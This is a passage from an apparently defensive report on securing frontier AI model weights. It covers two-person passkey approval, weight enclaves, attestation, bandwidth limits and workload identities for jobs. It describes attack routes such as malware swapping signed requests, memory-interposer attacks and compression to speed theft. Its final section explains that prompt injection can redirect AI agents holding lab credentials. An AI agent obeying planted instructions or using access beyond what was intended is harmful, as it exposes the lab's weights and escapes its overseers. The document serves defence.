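5. The service recalculates both challenges from the stored record and checks both assertions as it would at a login. It also confirms that the passkeys belong to two different people. Counting keys isn't enough, since every researcher in the example lab has two.
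6. The service carries out exactly the action in the record, once, and refuses to do so after the expiry time.

If anyone changes a single character of the record, its hash changes and neither signature matches. The random numbers keep an attacker from predicting a challenge or reusing an old signature, and the role stops the requester's signature from counting as the approval. None of this needs new hardware or a change to the browser. The lab can also keep the record, the random numbers, the assertions and the public keys as a log, which lets an investigator check months later whose keys signed which request.

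The service can enforce an approval's destination and expiry, but not its purpose. A researcher with approval to study activations can do anything the session permits until it ends, and the approver will normally have gone back to other work. Dual authorisation is therefore much stronger for a single action, such as copying a file to a named cluster, than for open-ended access.

The scheme also relies on the service, because someone who controls the server can display one record and hash another, or release the weights without signatures. RAND's rule that two people must approve changes to sensitive code is meant to make such tampering harder.

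### What the signer can't see

A security key receives only a hash of the request, and most keys have no display to show the text, so signers have to trust the computer in front of them.

Suppose an attacker controls a researcher's workstation through malware. The researcher asks to load checkpoint 41 on the interpretability cluster. The malware instead submits a request to copy the best model to a storage server the attacker can reach, and passes the challenge for that request to the security key. The screen still shows checkpoint 41. The researcher touches the key, and the service receives a valid signature on a request the researcher never saw.

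The approver can catch this because their workstation is a different machine and displays the record that the service actually stored. If that workstation is free of malware, the approver sees a request to copy the best model and can ask the researcher about it. They should ask in person or by phone, since malware on the researcher's laptop could answer a chat message. Unless the approver is careless, the attacker has to control both workstations for the attack to work.

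Malware can also disguise an approval request as a login, just as it can disguise one login as another. A lab can give its approvers a separate security key, kept in a drawer and registered only for approvals. Malware can't get an approval signed until the approver plugs that key in, which they'll do only when they expect to approve something.

The FIDO Alliance's first login protocol, UAF, offered a more complete answer in 2014. Its transaction confirmation option let an authenticator with a secure display show the user the text of a transaction and sign a hash of what it displayed. WebAuthn Level 1 adopted the idea in 2019 as two optional extensions, one for short texts and one for other content such as images. The major browsers never implemented them. W3C expects the features in its standards to have working implementations, and Level 2 dropped both extensions in 2021. Manufacturers probably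 had little reason to add a screen that no browser could use, and browser makers probably had little reason to support the extensions when few devices could show the text.

A narrower version still exists for online shopping in W3C's Secure Payment Confirmation, which Chrome supports. The browser displays the payee and the amount and includes them in the signed client data. This stops a dishonest web page from misdescribing a payment. It doesn't help against malware on the computer, which can alter what the browser displays, and it doesn't cover requests for model weights.

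A signing extension proposed for a later version of WebAuthn, probably Level 4, wouldn't solve the problem, because the authenticator still wouldn't show the user what it was signing. The extension would let a website have an authenticator create an extra key pair and sign arbitrary data with it, without wrapping the data in WebAuthn's usual format. It is meant for digital identity documents and other systems that expect a plain signature. For approvals, dropping the usual format could even be a step back, since that format records the origin.

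Some devices do show users what they are approving. In 2008, IBM's laboratory in Zurich presented a USB stick for online banking with its own screen and buttons. The stick connected to the bank's server through the customer's computer, but encryption kept the computer from reading or changing the data. Customers checked each payment on the stick's screen. Google built a similar function into Android 9 in 2018. An app could send a short text to a protected part of the phone, which displayed it and signed it after the user pressed a physical button. Few phones apart from Google's own supported this. Hardware wallets for cryptocurrency are now the most common devices of this kind.

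A lab could build on any of these designs, but it would have to write its own software, because WebAuthn has no standard way to pass the record to the device. The device would need to receive the full record, display it, compute the hash itself and sign the result. The text also has to be short enough to read on a small screen. "Copy best model to storage 9" is easier to check than a 64-character file hash, so the lab should give weights and destinations fixed, readable names. Until such devices are available, a workstation used only for approvals is a reasonable substitute. It can be simpler than a researcher's machine because it doesn't have to run research code.

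### How much a second person helps

To see what the rule can achieve, suppose that each authorised person independently has a 1% chance per year of becoming compromised, whether by turning dishonest, giving in to pressure or losing control of their workstation and key. The 1% figure is illustrative.

With n people and a yearly chance p, the chance that at least one is compromised is

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

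To get the chance of at least two, subtract the chance of exactly one:

P(at least two) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ − np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

For 50 authorised people, the first formula gives a yearly risk of about 39% and the second about 9%. For 10 people, the risks are about 10% and 0.4%. If one person can take the weights alone, a lab with 50 authorised people should expect an incident within a few years. Requiring two people cuts the yearly risk by a factor of more than four in a group of 50, and more than 20 in a group of 10.

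Limiting how many people have access and requiring a second person's approval reinforce each other. If n people have access and each has probability p of being compromised, then when np is small, the chance of at least one compromise is roughly np and the chance of at least two is roughly (np)²/2. Halving the group therefore halves the first risk and cuts the second to about a quarter. This supports the experts in RAND's study who wanted access cut to the low tens, at least for labs that also require a second approval.

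Two people compromised in the same year can carry out a theft only if they are compromised at the same time, work for the same attacker and can approve each other's requests. The lab can make the last condition harder to meet by having the service pick the approver at random. If exactly two of the 50 are compromised, the chance that the service picks the accomplice for any one request is 1 in 49, or about 2%. But if the thief can cancel and try again, 20 attempts raise the chance to about 34%. The service should keep the same approver when someone resubmits a request, and the security team should look into repeated cancellations.

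Having a small, separate group of approvers also lowers the risk. If 45 people can only make requests and five others can only approve them, an attacker needs one person from each group, and the yearly chance of compromise falls from about 9% to under 2%. But the five approvers become obvious targets, so the 1% chance assumed for each person is probably too low for them. They also handle every request, which makes it harder to give each one proper attention.

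### When the two people aren't independent

The independence assumption is the weakest part of this calculation. Each of the lower rows in the next table changes one assumption and keeps the others the same. The added figures are again illustrative.

| Assumption | 50 people | 10 people |
|---|---|---|
| One person can act alone | 39% | 10% |
| Two people needed, all independent | 9% | 0.4% |
| A lone compromised person recruits a colleague in one case out of ten | 12% | 1.3% |
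| An attacker has a 2% yearly chance of taking over a tool that controls everyone's workstation | 11% | 2.4% |
| An honest approver grants half of all malicious requests | 24% | 5% |

Collusion is the most familiar problem. Colleagues are often friends and may share a grievance or a political conviction, so one person's decision to steal makes another's more likely. RAND points out that recruiters can hide whom they work for and pose as someone who shares the employee's goals. For example, they can tell a person who thinks AI is advancing too fast that the theft will slow it down. The first recruit can then use the same story on a friend. NIST suggests rotating approval duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Choosing approvers from another team should help too, but a colleague on the same project can better judge whether a request makes sense.

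Colleagues can also provide warnings. RAND cites a US Department of Defense report which found that in almost 40% of cases where employees were convicted of taking data, other people had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest. An approver has a reason to pay attention and a chance to ask questions, but only if the lab makes it easy to report suspicions and doesn't punish people for refusing requests.

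Routine approval has the largest effect in the table, and it develops without any action by an attacker. If 50 researchers each need approval every morning, the approvers handle 50 requests a day, almost all of them legitimate, and will soon approve them without reading. If they grant nine out of ten malicious requests, the risk for the larger group rises to 36%, close to the risk with no second person. The experiments with hidden logins suggest how easily this can happen, since almost everyone touched the key again when the computer appeared to prompt them.

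The best remedy is to ask for approval less often. A lab could approve a project for a week at a time if the work goes through an interface that can't release the weights, and reserve individual approvals for copying files, changing the interface or adding people. It can also test its approvers by occasionally sending fake requests, as security teams do with phishing emails. An approver who has recently approved a fake request will probably read the next request more carefully, and the lab can replace the assumed 50% with the measured share of fake requests that were approved.

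The rule is also harder to follow in an emergency. If the inference servers fail at 3 a.m., the engineer on duty may not have time to wait for a colleague to wake up. NIST advises organisations to consider this problem where an immediate response protects public safety. Giving one person emergency access would create the kind of bypass that RAND warns about, and an attacker could cause an outage in order to use it. Keeping two people on call is safer. It costs more, but restarting a server rarely requires anyone to copy the weights.

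An attacker can defeat the rule without involving either person by taking over the system that manages the company's laptops. Most companies administer all their laptops from one central system, which can install software on any of them, so the attacker can put malware on both the requester's and the approver's workstations. This matters most to a lab that has already kept the group small. In the table's group of 10, a 2% chance of such a takeover accounts for most of the remaining 2.4% risk, so cutting the number of people further would barely help.

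Approvers also share the approval page, so tampering with it can deceive all of them. In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, whose transfers needed several people's signatures. They had altered the signers' web interface to display a routine transfer while the signers' hardware wallets received a different one. The wallets had screens but didn't show the transaction in a form people could readily check, so additional signers would have relied on the same false page.

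The lab can keep the two approvals independent by managing the approvers' workstations with a different system, run by different administrators, and by displaying requests in a separate program that reads the stored record and computes the challenge itself. Then control of either the company's management tool or the weights service's web page would not be enough to deceive both people. For the few actions that copy the full weights, a waiting period like the one RAND recommends for code changes would give the rest of the security team time to object.

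## The case for keeping people away from the weights

Even with two-person approval, the researcher still gets a session that can read the weights. The most drastic of the four views is that no session should be able to produce a copy of them. The researcher would instead send a job to the machines that hold the weights and get results back. It would then matter much less who opened the session or how, because a thief with the researcher's security key, PIN and laptop, and even a willing accomplice, would also get only results.

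In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Nevo, a co-author of RAND's study, wants labs to harden every interface to the weights against copying, including the ones their own staff use. As in the RAND study, this could mean capped channels for some staff and an isolated network for others.

### The SL5 draft

In a draft standard published in March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues turn this idea into a design with two nested zones. The outer zone is an air-gapped network, with no connection to any outside network. The lab develops, trains and internally uses its most sensitive models there. The network can span several sites, including offices, if each link between them passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers.

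Inside this network are the weight enclaves, which contain the weights and every system that works on them directly. That includes training, inference and interpretability research. Stricter rules apply there:

- Only approved software runs, and the lab must test and cryptographically sign it first.
- Nobody may use an interactive coding environment, so a researcher can't open a command line and type code that runs at once.
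- Hardware limits how fast data can leave.
- Each enclave occupies a single facility and has no direct network link to any other enclave. Transfers too large for the outbound limit travel on encrypted physical media.

The ban on interactive coding removes a thief's most useful tool, since anyone with a command line can usually copy files. The outbound limit is a backup in case the other rules fail. The surrounding rooms have no wireless devices, and shielded racks weaken radio emissions by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power.

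This first draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. The task force wants labs to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to activate it within six months of deciding to. The draft's only control from NIST's "identification and authentication" family, IA-3, concerns AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models. The lack of a rule on how users log in is not evidence against passkeys, because a lab can hand out security keys far faster than it can build a shielded data centre, and the government baselines that later versions will build on already cover user logins.

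IA-3 requires each accelerator to prove its identity with a key anchored in its hardware. Accelerators that share a job must check one another before they exchange data, without relying on their host computers. They must also be able to prove to a remote server which firmware they started with.

### How a machine earns the decryption key

A lab can keep encrypted weights in ordinary storage, because they are useless without the key. What matters then is who or what receives the key. Under confidential computing, it goes only to a protected area of a machine, called a trusted execution environment, which other software on the machine can't read, including the operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), which Anthropic wrote with an AI security company, contains a reference design. In outline, it works like this:

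1. **Measured start-up.** As the machine starts, it computes a hash of each piece of software before running it. A security chip combines the hashes into a running value:

   new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next piece)

   where H is a hash function such as SHA-256. Software can add to this value but can't set it freely, so malicious software that loads later can't erase the evidence.
2. **Signed report.** The protected program creates a temporary key pair. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurements and the temporary public key.
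3. **Policy check.** A key server verifies the signature and compares the measurements with its list of approved software. It should refuse any machine that has debugging switched on.
4. **Key release.** The server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. Other software on the machine may relay this message but can't read it.
5. **Decryption.** In the strongest version, the accelerator itself produces the report and receives the key. The weights then exist in readable form only inside the accelerator, which encrypts its results before sending them out.

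Passkey attestation works similarly, but it describes a security key only once, at registration. The machine's report also covers the running software, and the machine needs a new report each time it requests the key. Nobody has to be present, so the method suits automated jobs.

Many accelerators can't yet do the last step alone. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* sketches a workaround in which a small program called the loader decrypts the weights in an isolated virtual machine and passes them only to the accelerator. Most of the inference software stays outside the loader, so engineers can change it often without putting the weights at risk. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code.

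### Where people still need a passkey

The key server can check that a machine runs approved software, but people decide what to approve. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the server's policy can in effect decrypt the weights. In their example, an attacker takes over a lab's administrator account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights in storage, adds one line to the policy and decrypts them, without attacking any trusted hardware.

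This is the strongest reason to doubt that an enclave removes the insider problem. The enclave does reduce the problem to a few decisions, and the lab can require two people to sign each one with hardware passkeys, using the same kind of signed record as for any other approval.

| Decision | What the record should contain | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a program for the enclave | Hash of the source code and the expected measurement | Someone adds code that leaks the weights |
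| Change the key server's policy | The old and new rules | Someone authorises their own machine |
| Bring the key server online | The model, the machine and the time window | Someone requests the key when nobody is watching |
| Move weights on physical media | The drive's serial number, destination and couriers | Someone makes an extra copy |

These requests are rare enough for approvers to read each one carefully.

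Engineers review source code before approving it, but the enclave runs a compiled program, so an attacker who controls the build server can add code the reviewers never saw. A reproducible build closes this gap because anyone who compiles the same source gets exactly the same file. Each approver's workstation can then build the program itself and compare its hash with the hash of the build server's version before the approver touches the key.

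The lab also has to remove old entries from the list of approved programs as carefully as it adds new ones. If it retires a program because of a security flaw but leaves it on the list, an attacker can start the flawed version, which will still receive the key because it is approved, and then exploit the flaw.

The lab must also choose where to keep the key. A cloud provider's key service is convenient, but the provider could technically use the key, and so could anyone who takes over the lab's account. The lab could instead run its own key server, which is hard to build securely, or generate the key inside the trusted execution environment and keep it there. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 as effectively demanding this last option. It prevents an administrator from exporting the key, but gives even more power to the people who approve the code that runs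 there.

None of this protects other copies of the weights, such as an old backup or an unencrypted copy left on a training cluster. For the most dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest denying even the developer direct access to the weights from the start of training.

### Turning size into a defense

An outbound bandwidth limit doesn't depend on recognising the attacker. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, whatever method they used.

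In May 2025, Anthropic announced preliminary bandwidth limits around the environments that hold its weights. Security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time until an attacker would find it very difficult to take the weights before being detected, even after compromising many of the company's other systems.

Limiting transfer speed makes model weights slow to copy. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 10¹² bytes, or one terabyte. At 1 megabyte (10⁶ bytes) per second, copying it takes 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days. This speed is illustrative, since Anthropic hasn't published its own limit.

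| Outbound speed | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Most that can leave in eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 125 MB per second (a one-gigabit line) | 2.2 hours | 3.6 terabytes |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 28.8 gigabytes |
| 100 kB per second | 116 days | 2.9 gigabytes |

At the lowest speed, an intruder who controls a researcher's session for a whole working day leaves with at most 0.3% of the model.

Compression shortens these times. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) points out that a thief can shrink the weights further than normal use allows, because a thief can accept a file that is slow and costly to unpack, while a company serving customers could not. A lab should therefore base its limit on the compressed size of the weights.

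The lab should also add up the data leaving all its enclaves. If ten of them hold the same model and each may send 100 kB per second, an attacker who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the model from each and have the whole copy in 11.6 days instead of 116. An attacker may also stay below an alarm threshold for months, so the lab needs to track the total amount sent as well as the current rate.

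The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the results that have to leave. At roughly four bytes of text per token, 100 kB per second allows 25,000 tokens per second, which is ample for a research group. A public service that sends a million tokens per second needs 4 MB per second, and an attacker who took over that whole channel could copy the terabyte of weights in under three days. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rule depends on this size difference and call for other controls where it doesn't hold. They suggest reducing the output, for instance by removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave the enclave.

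Text also compresses much better than weights, so a lab can tighten the limit without losing output. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model should answer only short questions from a weaker model, which then writes the full reply outside.

### What the hardware can't yet guarantee

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current accelerators fall short of what the design needs. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a trusted execution environment in the computer's main processor, so an attacker who breaks that processor's protection threatens the accelerator too. Commercial vendors also exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

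Signed code doesn't fully solve the problem either. A compromised host computer can call approved operations in an unintended order and combine their outputs into a leak. The draft calls this a composition attack, and current accelerators have no defense against it. The firmware could enforce an approved sequence, as Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, has demonstrated. A lab could also bundle many operations into one larger unit and verify that it leaks nothing. This doesn't need the chip maker's help but may be more complicated for the lab.

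The main processors have had serious failures of their own. In 2025, researchers disclosed two physical attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes how both use an interposer, a small device placed between a memory module and its slot. Current processors encrypt this memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same result until the key changes. TEE.fail infers secrets from these repetitions. Battering RAM makes several addresses lead to one memory location, which also exposes secrets. Fixing the weakness requires new encryption hardware inside the processor, so existing machines will remain vulnerable.

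The damage can extend beyond the machine under attack. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports that TEE.fail extracted a key that attestation depends on from processors with Intel's TDX technology. An attacker with such a key could forge a report that an ordinary computer is a protected one, and a key server that trusted the report would send that computer the decryption key.

*TEE Anchor* notes that these attacks need someone to install the interposer by hand, which is much harder in a closely guarded data centre. That protects against a remote hacker, but less so against a bribed technician or a cloud company whose staff control the building, which was Habryka's concern. The SL5 draft addresses this with a rule that two authorised people must always be present, and with accelerators that detect tampering and may erase their secrets in response.

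Guards can't stop an attack that needs no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* demonstrated one in May 2026 against AMD's 2021 EPYC Milan processors. The attack ran code on the security processor inside the chip, then read the secret seed from which the chip derives its attestation keys. A lab can remove that generation from the key server's policy, but it has to learn about the flaw before an attacker uses it.

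A lab can limit the harm from forged reports by accepting only the individual chips recorded in its inventory, as it can with security keys by serial number. A key extracted from a processor bought elsewhere would then be useless. On an air-gapped network, the attacker's machine must also reach the key server, obtain the encrypted weights and then get them out of the building. The attacks are therefore a stronger argument against relying on attestation alone than against using enclaves.

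Better chips will take years, because manufacturers have to design these protections in from the start. Thiergart and colleagues want labs to tell chip makers their requirements early and test a sample of each delivery, for instance by checking that the accelerators reject unsigned firmware. The draft still lists whether suitable accelerators will arrive in time as an open question.

### The cost to research

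The rules would probably slow interpretability researchers most. They often run a short program on a model's internal signals, look at the result, change a line and run it again. Suppose a researcher makes 20 changes in an afternoon. If testing, reviewing and signing each change took an hour, the same work would take 20 hours, or two and a half working days.

Trusted execution environments also make debugging harder. They disable breakpoints, traces and performance counters because an attacker could use them to read protected data, but engineers normally use the same tools to find out why a training run crashed or is slow.

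Training across several sites may become impossible. Large runs constantly exchange updates between accelerators, but the draft confines each enclave to one facility and sends large transfers out on physical media. Thiergart and colleagues suggest, as a speculative example, a form of reinforcement learning that synchronises the sites once a day using drives carried between them, and they ask for better ideas.

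In May 2025, Thiergart warned that the extreme compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies, and asked whether inference could continue at SL5 at all. If only one lab adopts these rules, it may also fall behind its competitors.

Most experiments don't need the most valuable weights. A researcher can write and debug a program on a smaller model outside the enclave, where the draft allows rapid prototyping, and submit only the finished version for signing. The lab can also approve a general analysis tool once and let researchers choose the prompts and the part of the model to examine.

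Such a tool has to be flexible enough for research without letting users read out the weights. Much of a model consists of matrices of weights that multiply their inputs. Someone who can choose enough inputs to a matrix and see the exact outputs can calculate the matrix. Reviewing the tool's code may not reveal this, because each request looks like ordinary research. The outbound limit is a better last defense than code review because it still applies to the results.

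Nevo instead replies that labs should develop the tools now and decide later whether to use them. A lab would take on the full burden only if its models became important enough to national security. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot facilities that support inference but not the initial training of models. Starting with inference is sensible because it runs the same program again and again, so a lab can review that program thoroughly and change it rarely. Research code changes constantly, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic left training and interpretability out of their design.

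### What labs had in place in 2026

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its August 2026 report lists outbound bandwidth limits among ten notable controls, but according to rud.is, the company redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which. Outsiders therefore can't tell how tight the limits are or where exceptions apply.

Anthropic's view of full isolation changed during the year. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, it wrote on 5 May that early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. On 19 October it reported prototyping its main research workflows under extreme security, including the changes needed for air-gapped operation. The project mostly ran workloads to measure lost productivity. It did not focus on corresponding physical security, though the company added data-centre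 security to a separate set of goals due by July 2027. Anthropic plans to deploy inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future" and has begun putting some of the necessary controls into production.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security work that already runs in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds. Users need at least a Secret clearance and must work from accredited networks. This suggests that inference can run under strict isolation, at least for a limited group of users. In February, the programme's most capable model was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not the company's best model at the time.

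Other developers have a commercial reason to adopt the same technology, because customers want to keep their data private. Cohere's *Security Model* documents a confidential-computing service and warns that in a conventional deployment the infrastructure provider can read anything in a machine's memory. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a post on LessWrong, argues that if the weights are decrypted only inside such a system, stealing them means breaking the protections that also guard customers' queries. It gives about a 70% chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic will launch private clouds by mid-2027.

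These services would protect weights during inference, where isolation is easiest. For research, the most useful evidence would be the loss of productivity that Anthropic has been measuring, but its October update includes no figure.

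## How automated jobs and AI agents can be authenticated

Most reads of a lab's weights come from programs, and nobody is there to touch a security key when a job like the example lab's 2 a.m. evaluation runs. The argument for controlling access with passkeys therefore depends on whether the lab can verify as much about a job as it can about a researcher.

### Why WebAuthn needs a person

W3C calls registration and login "ceremonies", meaning network protocols that include people as well as computers. The user consents by making an authorisation gesture, which is a physical interaction with the authenticator such as a touch. In W3C's glossary, consent includes reading and understanding the prompt. Browsers can sign people in silently with some kinds of saved login, but passkeys "always require user interaction". A website can have a passkey created without a touch if the user has already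 agreed, but there is no such option for logging in.

An automated job can't consent by touching a security key. One workaround is to leave a key plugged into the server and turn off the touch requirement, which OpenSSH allows if the server's settings permit it. The private key still can't leave the device, but any program that can reach the USB port can get a signature at any time, so an intruder no longer has to wait for somebody to log in. A WebAuthn server would reject the signature because the flags byte shows that nobody touched the key. A small motor that presses the button would get past this check because the flag would wrongly indicate that a person was present. If the service also requires a PIN, the lab has to store it where the job can read it, and an intruder can probably read it too.

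Another workaround is a software authenticator. Its signatures are valid, but they don't show that a person approved the login, and an intruder can copy the private key. The virtual authenticators that W3C defines for testing websites are an example. One setting determines whether the user consents, with a default of "true", and another determines whether the PIN or fingerprint check succeeds. The software can also imitate a USB device, and a single command returns all its passkeys, including the private keys. A service that requires attestation from approved hardware would reject these passkeys, so the lab would have to make an exception for its jobs, and attackers could use the same exception.

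With either workaround, the log shows a person logging in at 2 a.m. when nobody did.

### Giving a program its own identity

The alternative is a workload identity, a credential issued to a running program rather than to a person. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) is a widely used standard for these credentials, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Each program gets a name, such as spiffe://lab.example/eval/nightly. Here, lab.example is the trust domain, the set of programs whose identities come from one authority.

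SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes a central server that signs identities and an agent, a small helper program, on each machine. (This agent has nothing to do with AI agents.) The server keeps a register of programs. The entry for the nightly job lists the machines it may run on and the properties it must have, which SPIRE calls selectors. The job then gets its identity as follows:

1. When a machine in the evaluation cluster starts, its SPIRE agent proves to the server which machine it is on. The proof can be a private key in the machine's TPM, a document from the cloud provider, or a one-time token that an administrator enters during installation.
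2. The server checks the proof and issues the SPIRE agent a certificate of its own.
3. The SPIRE agent uses this certificate to fetch the register entries for its machine. It generates a key pair for each program and has the server sign a certificate for it.
4. At 2 a.m. the job starts and requests its identity from the SPIRE agent on the same machine. It doesn't need a password.
5. The SPIRE agent gets the job's process number from the operating system and uses it to look up the job's properties, such as the account it runs under.
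6. If the properties match the register entry, the SPIRE agent gives the job its certificate and private key.

A lab can authenticate an automated job by checking where and how it runs, without keeping a password in a configuration file. The *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*, from CNCF, the foundation that hosts the project, describes verification that covers both the machine and the way the program got onto it.

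The strength of this check depends on the selectors in the job's register entry. If they specify only an account name and a file path, anyone who can replace the file gets the job's identity. SPIRE can also check a hash of the executable file, but for a Python script the executable is the Python interpreter, which is the same for every script. A better selector is the digest, or hash, of the container image, which contains the script and all its libraries.

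The method also depends on the security of the machine. The server helps check the machine, but only the SPIRE agent checks the program. SPIFFE (2020) describes this agent as the component that gives identities to the applications on its machine. An attacker who controls the operating system can therefore make the agent misidentify programs or take the keys from its memory, and then impersonate every program registered on that machine. The server limits the damage by sending each agent only the registration entries it is authorised to have. A lab can use this by reserving some machines for jobs that use the weights and keeping general research code off them.

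### TPM keys and credentials that expire

A TPM gives the machine something close to a device-bound passkey. The manufacturer installs a key in each chip, and the lab can record the public half on delivery. When the machine joins the cluster, its TPM creates a second key for signing. The server then encrypts a random secret so that only a TPM holding both keys can recover it. If the machine returns the right secret, the signing key must be in that chip.

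The job's own key usually has weaker protection, because the SPIRE agent generates it in software and passes it to the job. An intruder on the machine can copy the key, so its certificate should expire quickly. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) recommends short-lived credentials for the same reason. The paper is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The draft calls fixed API keys, the long passwords that many programs use, an "antipattern" because they typically last a long time, are hard to replace and work for anyone who has a copy. It encourages labs and companies to keep private keys in hardware where possible but doesn't require it.

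A thief who steals a ten-minute credential for a service that distributes model weights can copy 75 gigabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second line before the credential expires. That is 7.5% of a one-terabyte model. The limit holds only if the service also stops transfers in progress when the credential expires. But an intruder who stays on the machine can get a new credential every ten minutes, just as malware on a laptop can wait for the next login.

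One type of SPIFFE credential is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it, so a thief who finds a copy in a log file can use it until it expires. A certificate used with mutual TLS prevents this, but many clusters put a proxy in front of their services. The proxy ends the job's encrypted connection and opens another, so the service receives the proxy's certificate instead of the job's.

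A proof token avoids this problem. The job has an identity token that contains its public key, and it signs a new proof for each request. In simplified form:

proof = Sign(job's private key, recipient ‖ expiry ‖ unique number ‖ SHA-256(identity token))

A thief who copies only the identity token can't produce a proof. Kasselman and colleagues warn that a proof isn't tied to the encrypted connection, so someone who intercepts it could try to replay it. The service should check that the proof names it as the recipient and reject any proof whose unique number it has already seen.

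### How workload identities compare with passkeys

| Property | Device-bound passkey | Workload identity |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The browser and security key restrict it to one RP ID | Every service in the trust domain can verify it, and each decides which programs to accept |
| Non-exportability | The private key is designed never to leave the device | A TPM can protect the machine's key, but the job's key is usually in ordinary memory |
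| Attestation | Describes the device, once, at registration | Describes the machine when it joins and the program whenever it requests its identity |
| Human consent | A touch at every login, usually with a PIN or fingerprint | None when the job runs |
| Lifetime | Until the lab removes it | Often minutes or hours |

The wider scope is less dangerous for a job than for a person. Jobs don't click on links in emails, and with mutual TLS the job's signature covers the server's side of the connection, so a relay through a fake server fails. The weights service still has to list the exact programs it accepts, because accepting every identity under lab.example would let any program in the lab read the weights.

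An automated job can use attestation to provide evidence about the machine and software it runs on, whereas a researcher's passkey login provides no such evidence about their laptop. If the job's private key can be copied, short-lived credentials partly make up for that weakness. Nothing can replace human consent while a job runs unattended, so someone has to approve the job beforehand.

### A signed manifest for the nightly job

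The researcher can consent in advance by signing a manifest, a short description of what the job may do. For the nightly evaluation it might contain:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Code | SHA-256 digest of the container image |
| Model | Checkpoint 41, with a hash of the file |
| Program | spiffe://lab.example/eval/nightly |
| Schedule | One run a night, between 2 and 6 a.m. |
| Output | Test scores, at most 50 megabytes |
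| Expiry | 14 days after signing |

The system then works like this:

1. The build system packages the evaluation code and reports the digest of the image.
2. The researcher reads the manifest, enters the PIN and touches the security key. As with an approval request, the service computes the challenge from the manifest.
3. At 2 a.m. the scheduler starts the image on a machine in the weight enclave, and the job obtains its workload identity from SPIRE.
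4. The job presents this identity and the manifest to a broker, a server that issues access credentials. The broker checks the researcher's signature, the schedule and the expiry date. It then issues a credential that lasts ten minutes and contains the job's public key and a hash of the manifest.
5. The enclave's key server checks the credential and has the job prove that it holds the matching private key. It also checks the researcher's signature for itself and compares the hardware's report of the running code with the digest in the manifest.
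6. If everything matches, the key server releases the key that decrypts the weights. The ten minutes cover only the start of the job. The enclave stops the run at 6 a.m. and blocks any output above the limit.

The manifest doesn't have to be secret, because a thief who copies it can only request the same program on the same model. But its signature stays valid for two weeks, unlike a normal login challenge, which works only once. The key server therefore has to count the runs, or an attacker could start the job hundreds of times.

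Signing every day would keep the consent more recent, but it would add another routine touch that people stop thinking about. Two weeks is a reasonable compromise, since any change to the code changes the digest and requires a new signature anyway.

The arrangement can still fail in several places:

| Who or what is compromised | What the attacker can do | What still limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
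| The researcher or their workstation | Get a valid signature on a manifest for a harmful program | A second person's review of the code, and the limit on outbound data |
| The build system | Add hidden code and report the digest of the altered image | A second build on an independent machine, and the limit on outbound data |
| The broker | Issue credentials to any program at any time | The key server's own checks of the signature and the code |

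A compromised build system is the hardest of these to notice, because the researcher signs the digest it reports and the enclave runs the code that matches that digest. As with any other program in the enclave, the remedy is a reproducible build that the lab repeats on a second machine under different administrators.

If the key server accepted the broker's credential alone, whoever controlled the broker could decrypt every model. The key server should therefore also check a researcher's signature on each job's manifest, so that an attacker who controls the broker can start only jobs that a researcher has already signed. It also needs its own list of researchers' public keys, because the attacker could add a key to a list fetched from the broker and use it to sign new manifests. Two people should have to approve any change to the key server's list. A compromised broker can still refuse every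 request, which would stop the lab's work but wouldn't expose the weights.

### AI agents that hold credentials

An AI agent is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. Kasselman and colleagues treat agents as workloads, and a lab can give them identities through SPIRE like any other program. A signed manifest guarantees much less about an agent, because the agent's digest fixes only the code that calls the model, whereas the nightly job's digest fixes what the job will do. The model's output determines the agent's actions at run time, and that output depends partly on the text the model reads. An attacker can plant instructions in that text, which is called prompt injection.

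The easiest way to give an agent access is to let it use the researcher's session. The weights service then can't distinguish the agent from the researcher, and the agent can do everything the researcher is allowed to do. If the agent also controls the browser, it can start a login, and the researcher may approve it by touching the security key out of habit. It is safer to run agents on a machine that can't access the key or the researcher's session tokens. An agent with a job's credential has narrower access, but it can still use that access for purposes nobody intended.

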